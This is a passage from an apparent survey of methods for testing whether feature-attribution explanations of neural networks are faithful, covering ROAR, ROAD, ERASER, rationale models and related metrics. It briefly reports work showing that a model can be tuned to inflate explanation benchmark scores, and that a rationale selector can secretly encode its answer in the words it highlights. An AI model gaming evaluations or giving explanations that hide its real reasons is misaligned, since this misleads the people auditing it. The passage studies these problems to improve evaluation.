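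Critics usually add that nobody can tell how much of the drop in score comes from losing the features and how much from the input being unfamiliar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. For a particular trained model, they argue, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model familiar with the altered input would have had different training data, so it would have been a different model.

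Hase and colleagues argue that importance scores from out-of-distribution inputs are socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. When an explanation marks "boring" as important, people assume the model learned from its data to treat the word as evidence. But the model learned nothing about out-of-distribution inputs from its training data, so its response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights, its architecture and its training settings.

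They illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder called a mask token and subtracts the new score from the old one. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the data did not determine its score. Two training runs could both give "awful" a negative-sentiment score of 0.95 but give the placeholder 0.10 and 0.90. The importance of "awful" would then be 0.85 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Deletion tests have the same problem because they use the same scores.

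To make masked inputs familiar to the model, they add a second copy of every text during training, which keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This method, which they call counterfactual training, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six text datasets.

To measure how strange masked texts are to a model, they hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and recorded the loss of accuracy. In ordinary models, the loss depended heavily on how they hid the words. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with an attention mask, which makes the network ignore the hidden positions. Plausible substitute words look the most natural, but averaging over them often gave accuracy more than ten points below the best method. This may be because a fluent substitute can change a sentence's meaning, and an accuracy test can't separate that effect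 from the effect of strange input. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between methods.

Counterfactual training also changed the test results, and in one comparison it changed which explanation method scored better. On a dataset of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and picked the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence the most. The drop averaged 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 after counterfactual training. On a dataset of sentence pairs, they kept only the words each explanation marked as important and measured how much confidence the model lost, so lower scores were better. They compared Anchors, which searches for words that nearly always preserve the prediction, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. In ordinary models, Anchors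 scored 11.9 and LIME 20.0. After counterfactual training, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME 27.1.

Unlike ROAR, which retrains a new model after removing features, this remedy lets researchers test single explanations on the model that will make the decisions. But by Hase and colleagues' own reasoning, a model trained on masked inputs is a different model, so its explanations don't show how an ordinary model works. The remedy therefore suits developers who are willing to deploy the newly trained version, but not an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the starting weights. *F-Fidelity* (2024) takes a related approach, fine-tuning the model (training it further) to reduce the out-of-distribution problem, and outperformed earlier metrics on several types of data.

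The objection also matters if developers want good scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a text model's removal scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Their method works because a model can distinguish between a complete text, a highlighted passage and the text left without that passage, and can respond differently to each.

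### Why raw scores cannot be compared across models

Even a perfect explanation can get a poor AOPC. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with small formulas that take four inputs, each 0 or 1. When all four are 1, every formula returns 1. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC any ranking of the inputs could get when the researcher sets them to 0 one at a time.

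| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Normalised value of a raw 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 | Impossible |

The exact attribution is known for the top two models because each input contributes its weight. This attribution scores 0.75 on one model and 0.90 on the other, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on a single input. The "or" model has a low maximum score because removing one of a pair of inputs has no effect while the other remains.

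The proposed correction rescales each score between its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Edin and colleagues then measured the limits for real language models by trying every order of removal on short reviews. The highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model, so researchers who only compare methods on a single model can usually skip it. Trying every order is infeasible for longer texts, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders. This takes about a minute for a hundred words on a model with 110 million parameters, though for one news dataset the search had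 to keep 200 times as many orders.

They name eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. So the lower scores after counterfactual training may partly reflect a model that relies on more words, or combines them differently, rather than the removal of out-of-distribution effects. The reversal between Anchors and LIME is more reliable evidence because it compares methods within each type of model. Normalisation doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem either, because the search for the highest AOPC uses the same masked inputs. The limit it finds may come from an order of masking that changes the prediction because the inputs are unusual.

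### When the output survives but the route changes

Hase and colleagues concluded that after counterfactual training, researchers should be comfortable choosing explanations that maximise the removal scores. Zhang and McMillan tested direct optimisation of explanations on ordinary image networks. Their program adjusts a nested series of masks so that the visible parts of the image raise the score as much as possible, then averages the masks into a heat map. On ResNet50, these maps reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but they consisted of scattered fragments.

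The fragments could be producing the right answer through internal features that the network hadn't relied on for the original image. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and test for it as follows:

1. Show the network the intact image and switch off channels in a late layer one at a time. A channel is a group of units that detects the same pattern across the image. Always choose the channel whose loss lowers the score most.
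2. Stop when the score falls below half its original value. The channels that are now off supported the original prediction.
3. Run the insertion test with those channels off, and divide the result by the normal insertion score. The ratio is called ρ.

A high ρ means that the map's insertion score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction. For the optimised maps, ρ was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged. In another check, the optimisation started from an entirely black image, with no photograph to explain, and still made the convolutional networks predict a requested category in 93% to 100% of cases.

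They then blocked any optimisation step that would push an internal signal further from its value on the intact image. On ResNet50, the strictest version lowered ρ to 0.42 and success on black images to 0.1%. The insertion score also fell, to 0.590, but was still slightly above that of the best existing method.

Zhang and McMillan say that tests of the output alone can't detect rerouting, but their optimised maps had the worst deletion score on ResNet50, 0.207 against 0.149 for the next worst methods. A researcher who ran both tests would have had reason to suspect a problem, but the scores wouldn't have shown what was wrong.

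The ρ test switches off channels, which can put the network into an unnatural internal state, so the out-of-distribution objection also applies to the network's internal activations. The test also has no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful. In an image transformer, where the test hid patches instead of channels, the optimised maps had a ratio of 0.453, close to the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods. The black-image check still separated the optimised maps from the constrained ones there, at 99.5% against 0.1%.

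## Does retraining the model after removal make the test fairer?

When black squares in a photograph lower a classifier's score, part of the drop may come from the squares being unfamiliar. One remedy is to train a new classifier on photographs that contain the squares and see how well it does the task. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

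### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with a constant mean colour.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
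5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If the attributions are good, accuracy should fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues also ran the test with two controls that use no information about the classifier. One removes pixels at random, and the other uses a standard filter that marks the edges in an image.

The ROAR paper first tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly under this ranking, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone, as it should when the removed features are uninformative.

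### Most methods did worse than random removal

The main experiments used the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet (everyday objects), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). With 90% of ImageNet's pixels removed at random and the network retrained, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. Without retraining, the original network got 0.5% on such images.

The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, so a lower number is better for an attribution method. Guided Backprop is a variant of gradients that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead.

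| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues report this for every level of removal, but their figures include small exceptions. With 10% of Birdsnap's pixels removed, for example, Guided Backprop did slightly better, leaving 58.5% accuracy compared with 60.1% for random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients without squaring them, did worse than all three. On Food 101, the network kept 83.1% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad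 ranked highest.

Part of the problem was that a pixel with a large negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking, even though it may matter a lot. Squaring the scores, with no averaging, made the basic methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the much larger gain from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

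### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR ranks pixels with one model and measures accuracy with another. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a drop in accuracy still means the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information.

The toy pneumonia classifier depends on the hospital's stamp, so a faithful map marks the stamp. A new classifier trained on images with the stamp removed could learn to recognise the hospital from some other detail, or to examine the lungs. Its accuracy might hardly change, and the faithful map would then get a poor score. Conversely, a map that marks a cue the original model ignores will get a good score if every new model needs that cue.

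In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that has some. In their example, the input is two independent coin flips and the label is the result of the first. The original map marks the first or the second flip, depending on the model, and ROAR removes the marked one. When that is the second flip, a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A map that always marks the first flip is the same for every model, so it has no information about any of them. But removing the first flip removes all information about the label, so this map scores better.

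*GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. This is useful when choosing features for a new model, but it is different from faithfulness.

### The shape of the removed region can reveal the class

Retraining also gives the new model something to learn from the removal itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this cue affects the score. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels the test removed) and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount that a reveals about b, in bits, and a bar introduces something already known. Then

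I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add to what the altered image already provides.

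Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, with both equally likely, so the class carries 1 bit of information. A good map marks the object, and the test paints it grey. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask's position reveals the class, so the second term is 1. The grey patch is visible in the image, so the mask adds no further information and the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, so the retrained classifier can be perfect without ever seeing an object, and the good map gets the worst possible score. If the fill blended into the background and made the mask undetectable, the third term would be 1 and the total 0, and the classifier would have to guess, as it should.

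This leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, not the pixel values, of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

### ROAD and noisy linear imputation

Their remedy is a fill that is harder to detect, which they call noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

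pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves the equations together. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot exact averages. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network, which hid the mask better but took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added false features, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

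They ranked eight attribution methods with each fill and compared the rankings from different versions of the test, using a rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
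| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Remove and Debias (ROAD) skips retraining, because retraining hardly changed the ranking once the fill was better. It tests the original model on images with the noisy linear fill. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Computing time matters because Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have required too many training runs.

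ROAD avoids the problem of the second model by not retraining, but the altered images are still not fully familiar to the original model. With half the pixels removed, again using the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 67.5% with retraining and 45.6% without. The gain in consistency also depends on the data. On a larger food dataset, the better fill slightly lowered the agreement between the two removal orders without retraining.

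### Blurry maps get better scores

Song and colleagues found another problem that ROAD doesn't solve. They blurred attribution maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a step that uses only the map can't add information about the model. But the Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. For ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76.

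That doesn't prove the blurred maps were worse explanations, because averaging a noisy measurement can bring each value closer to the truth even though it adds no information. A comparison between two kinds of random removal is harder to dismiss. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels, either scattered at random or in a single random rectangle, without using the model to choose them. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle.

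Some of the large lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had in the original ROAR results may therefore come from the shape of what they removed, because they removed whole objects while the random control removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle would have been a tougher control. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar effect. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its own map closed the gap. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

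### Recomputing importance after each removal

Redundancy is easier to see in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great", and a faithful explanation would highlight only that word. After the test masks "great" and retrains, the new model can use "liked" and remain just as accurate, which can make the explanation look wrong. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, recomputes the importance scores with the new model, then masks another 10% and repeats. Since the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method will highlight it next.

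They tested attention, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients on eight datasets with two kinds of network. No method was consistently the best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, but its results rarely justified the extra computation. On the diabetes notes from the attention dispute, gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version of the test, which shows that redundancy in the text can hide a method's faithfulness.

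Recursion makes the problem of the second model worse. When the test masks the fifth batch of words, it uses scores from a model trained on texts already missing 40% of their words. A good result therefore supports the explanation method on that task and architecture, but is weak evidence about any single explanation of the original model.

### Training once on masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, still mask the top words, recompute the scores and mask again, but they do not retrain the model between rounds. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its words at random. The finished model can then handle any amount of masking, so researchers can use it for every round. Hase and colleagues had trained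 on masked texts earlier, but with only a few fixed amounts of masking.

Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the model. They record the model's internal signals on randomly masked validation texts, then test statistically whether the signals differ on texts masked according to an explanation. This check can detect a mismatch but can't prove there is none. Across 16 datasets and nine explanation methods, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than those that use gradients. This is partly expected because the faithfulness test also masks words. One of the nine methods searches directly for the masking order with the best faithfulness score, so its score isn't independent evidence.

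The main variants deal with the objections as follows.

| Test | Scores the model it explains? | Are the altered inputs familiar? | Can redundancy hide importance? | Can the mask leak the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROAD | Yes | Partly | Yes | Less |
| Recursive ROAR | No | Yes | Much less | Yes |
| Masked fine-tuning | Yes, but the model needs special training | Yes, as far as the check can detect | Much less | No, because the training masks are random |

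### Making familiar inputs part of the definition

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further and wrote this kind of training into the definition of faithfulness. Under their definition, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. It has to meet two conditions:

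- Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included the altered inputs or states that the interventions produce.

Suppose an attribution implies that masking "boring" will lower the model's output by 2.0, and the measured drop is 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the attribution meets the agreement condition, but it fails on validity if the model never saw masked words in training. Madsen and colleagues use these two conditions to sort existing methods. Gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing a word. Methods that replace words with zeros or random words fail on validity.

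They also built a model, Steerling-8B, to meet the conditions. It has about 8 billion parameters and learns during pretraining to restore masked words, so replacing a word with a mask produces the kind of input it was trained on. Its benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

For single words, agreement holds automatically, because Steerling-8B's score for a word is defined as the change in output when a mask replaces it. Agreement is a real test only when words that interact, such as "not bad", are masked together. Validity is not guaranteed either, because the particular pattern of masks chosen by an explanation may still be unusual for a model fine-tuned on random masks. The statistical check on masked fine-tuning is useful for this reason.

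The validity condition is also open to dispute. Most language models are trained to predict the next word in text without masks, so under this definition no explanation that masks their words is faithful, even if it accurately predicts what masking does. An auditor can still measure how masking affects a model already in use. Hase and colleagues' argument implies, though, that this effect doesn't show what the model learned about the word.

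## How is a highlighted passage tested as the reason for a text model's answer?

Tests like ROAR score a ranking of all the words in a text, but readers usually get a rationale, which is a few highlighted words or sentences. The obvious checks are whether the model's answer depends on the highlighted words and whether those words alone are enough to produce it. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned these checks into two now widely used scores and released them with a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence.

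### The ERASER benchmark

The benchmark consists of seven existing English datasets in a common format. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means annotators marked the same words and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens (words or punctuation marks) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a medical treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome? | 4,761 | Not measured |
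| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the source support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 0.74 |

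In some of these datasets, annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it. A model would then lose points for relying on valid evidence that was unmarked, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in part of the three datasets with the longest texts.

Three scores measure plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with a human one. If a person marks "a truly superb film" and the model's rationale is "truly superb film", the two share three of four words, an overlap of 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match, and the matches go into an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's passages that are right with the share of the human passages it found. If the model highlights only "superb", the overlap is 0.25 and there is no match. A more lenient version computes F1 from single words and gives this rationale 0.40. For methods that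 score every word, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well the scores rank the human-marked words above the others.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For faithfulness, let m(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text x, and let r be the rationale.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

In an invented example, a model scores the review "I saw this on Friday and the acting was superb" 0.90 positive. Without "superb" the score is 0.55, and with "superb" alone it is 0.85. The rationale "superb" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so "superb" is a good rationale. The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, because a lower score means the passage is closer to sufficient.

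Suppose the review instead reads "The acting was superb and the music was brilliant", where "superb" and "brilliant" carry the same evidence. The full text still scores 0.90 and an empty text scores 0.40.

| Rationale | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "superb", "brilliant" | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
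| "music" | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| The whole review | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness gives "superb" and "music" nearly the same score, because "brilliant" keeps the model's confidence in its answer high when "superb" is removed. Sufficiency separates "superb" from "music", but it gives "superb" nearly the same score as "superb" and "brilliant" together, so it doesn't reveal that a rationale of "superb" alone leaves out half the evidence. A reader with both numbers could guess that another word supports the same answer, but couldn't tell whether the model combined the two words or would have given the same answer after reading only one.

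The last row shows that highlighting everything gets the best possible result on both scores, so DeYoung and colleagues fix the length of the highlight when a method scores every word. They either keep as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. If removing these shares of a review lowers the model's score by 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, the drops add up to 1.48. Like the original AOPC, their formula also counts the step where nothing is removed, so it divides this sum by six and gives 0.25.

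### What the first results showed

LIME, which alters the text much as the test does, had the best averaged comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. Attention's highlights tended to match people's more closely. On film reviews, attention scored higher than LIME on AUPRC (0.417 against 0.280) but lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, and attention sometimes did no better. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention reduced the model's confidence more (0.583) than keeping random words (0.487). On Evidence Inference, attention matched the human marks far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014), yet removing the words it ranked highest changed the output no more than removing random ones. However, the Evidence Inference model was poor at its task, and DeYoung and colleagues saw little difference between any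 of the rankings for poor models.

They called measuring faithfulness an open question and offered the two scores as a first version. The scores are vulnerable to the out-of-distribution objection, since a review reduced to one word is an unusual input, and the two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders.

### Models that predict from the passage alone

Another approach is to build a model that can't use anything except the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. One, the generator or selector, picks words from the text. The other, the predictor, receives only those words and produces the answer. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training minimises

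(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The λ values set how much brevity and continuity matter. Five adjacent words in the middle of a text add a penalty of 5λ₁ + 2λ₂, while five scattered ones add 5λ₁ + 10λ₂, so the selector learns to pick phrases. On beer reviews, it might select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the reason for a five-star appearance rating. Plausibility here is the share of selected words that come from sentences people had labelled as being about appearance. When the selector kept 14% of the words, this share was 96.3%, compared with 80.6% for an attention model.

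Selection is all-or-nothing, which makes this kind of training unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that the same design could get an F1 score anywhere from 0.49 to 0.83 on short film reviews, depending on the random seed. They split the job into three stages instead:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute importance scores for the words, using attention or gradients.
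2. Keep the top-scoring words or the top-scoring passage of each text and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left.

They call the method FRESH. The table gives the best F1 score of each design.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
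| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The argument for faithfulness is that the final classifier received only the rationale, so the rationale must contain everything the classifier used. The argument doesn't require the first stage's importance scores to be faithful. DeYoung and colleagues accepted this reasoning and called such models "inherently faithful", provided the two parts are independent. In ERASER they scored these models only on agreement with human rationales.

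The guarantee covers only the classifier from the third stage, not the one from the first stage, which read the whole text. FRESH therefore can't explain a model that is already in use. The final classifier also may not have relied on every word in the rationale.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify texts from the rationales. On Movie Reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's continuous passages, 99% with passages that other people had marked, and 84% with random passages of the same length as FRESH's. FRESH's advantage over random passages was smaller on MultiRC, where people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones.

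### How the selector can pass on the answer

The guarantee has a more serious weakness. The selector in a jointly trained model could classify the whole review, then highlight "the" if it is positive and "a" if it is negative. The predictor could learn this code and get every answer right. Sufficiency would be perfect because the predictor's output depends only on the highlighted word, but the highlight wouldn't explain why the review was classified as positive or negative. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more generally that a powerful enough selector can do the prediction itself and encode the result in its selection.

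In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case that, unlike a highlight of "the", nobody would notice. The word "Iran" leads the selector to the negative class, but something in training favours highlighting "disappointed". If the selector highlights "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already led it to the negative class, the predictor can rely on "disappointed" as a sign of that class. The reader sees an ordinary sentiment word and never learns that the model treats the name of a country as negative. ERASER's treatment of these models is weakest here, because a score for agreement with people would reward "disappointed".

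*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds that select-then-predict models may not always explain their own predictions faithfully, even though their appeal is that they seem to divide the input cleanly into relevant and irrelevant features.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to training the selector and predictor together. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that estimates the answer from any subset of the input. This predictor never learned a private code with the selector, so it could only guess the answer if given just "the". A selection that works with the predictor trained alongside the selector but fails with EVAL-X is probably carrying a code. The "Iran" case looks harder to catch this way, because "disappointed" is evidence of a negative review.

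FRESH trains its extractor without feedback from the final classifier. This removes the incentive to encode the answer in the choice of words, but it may not remove the possibility. The importance scores come from a model that has processed the full text and produced its own answer, so the choice of words can still depend on that answer. Jain and colleagues admit that they can't readily say why FRESH selected a particular rationale. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that the selector should be interpretable too, and questions what is interpretable about the model if it isn't.

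*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy, which reverses the order. The model first classifies the full text, and a selector then adds words to a rationale until the rationale alone gives the same prediction. The model being explained is then the one that is deployed, but the problem of redundancy returns. For the review with two words of praise, the procedure could stop at "superb" and leave out "brilliant".

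### Removing words by degrees

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every highlighted word alike. Two methods that both mark "like" and "movie" get the same scores even if one gives nearly all the importance to "like" and the other to "movie". In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) instead remove or keep parts of each word in proportion to its importance. If a method gives a word an importance of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in the list that represents the word to zero with probability 0.8, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability 0.8. Both use every word in the text, so nobody has to choose a length for the rationale. However, the scores now depend on how a method scales its importance values as well as on their order.

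They also normalise both scores by how much the model's score drops when the input is empty. For the first review, if an empty text scores 0.40, that drop is 0.50. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.90. Higher is now better for both.

Zhao and Aletras compared the metrics by pairing explanations from five attribution methods with random ones and counting how often each metric scored the real explanation as more faithful.

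| Metric | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness scored the real explanation above the random one more than half the time. Some of the failures may be ties, since the formulas turn any rise in the model's score into zero. Some of the real explanations may also have been no better than random ones, although the comparison assumes they were better.

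Soft scores have spread anyway. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two soft scores together to judge attributions for large language models. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use them in place of the hard scores in *EvalxNLP*, a software toolkit for comparing explanation methods. Such comparisons need careful reading, because the text and results of their case study on film reviews disagree. They call DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's signal with its value on a baseline input, the most faithful method, "particularly on soft metrics". But in their results, plain gradients score better than DeepLIFT on both soft scores, with 0.251 against 0.095 for comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and 0.001 against 0.018 for sufficiency, where lower is better.

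### Comparing a rationale with random words

ERASER compares against random rankings across a whole dataset. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes the comparison for each text and repeats it with more than one way of removing words.

Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model scores 0.78 positive, with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. An empty text scores 0.50. ICE keeps the rationale, removes everything else and measures how much of the original signal survives:

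retention = (score with only the rationale kept − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

Deleting the other words leaves a score of 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. Retrieval infill instead replaces the other words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would give away the label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which has a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39. ICE then does the same for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The rationale's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, here 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. Since ICE always keeps the rationale, it is a test of sufficiency and also can't detect evidence that the rationale leaves out.

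For a single text, a 92% win rate is only moderate evidence of faithfulness, though Basu and Chakraborty call it strong. By their formula, a rationale that beats 46 of 50 random sets has a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. Averages over the 500 texts in each dataset are much stronger evidence.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, using attention and gradients to choose the top 20% of words. When these words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one sentiment model, gradients sometimes put the most weight on "a" and ignored the adjectives. They describe all 18 as "anti-faithful", or worse than random. Only two have win rates below 40%, and the label is too strong for several that are between 45% and 50%, which is close to what random words would get.

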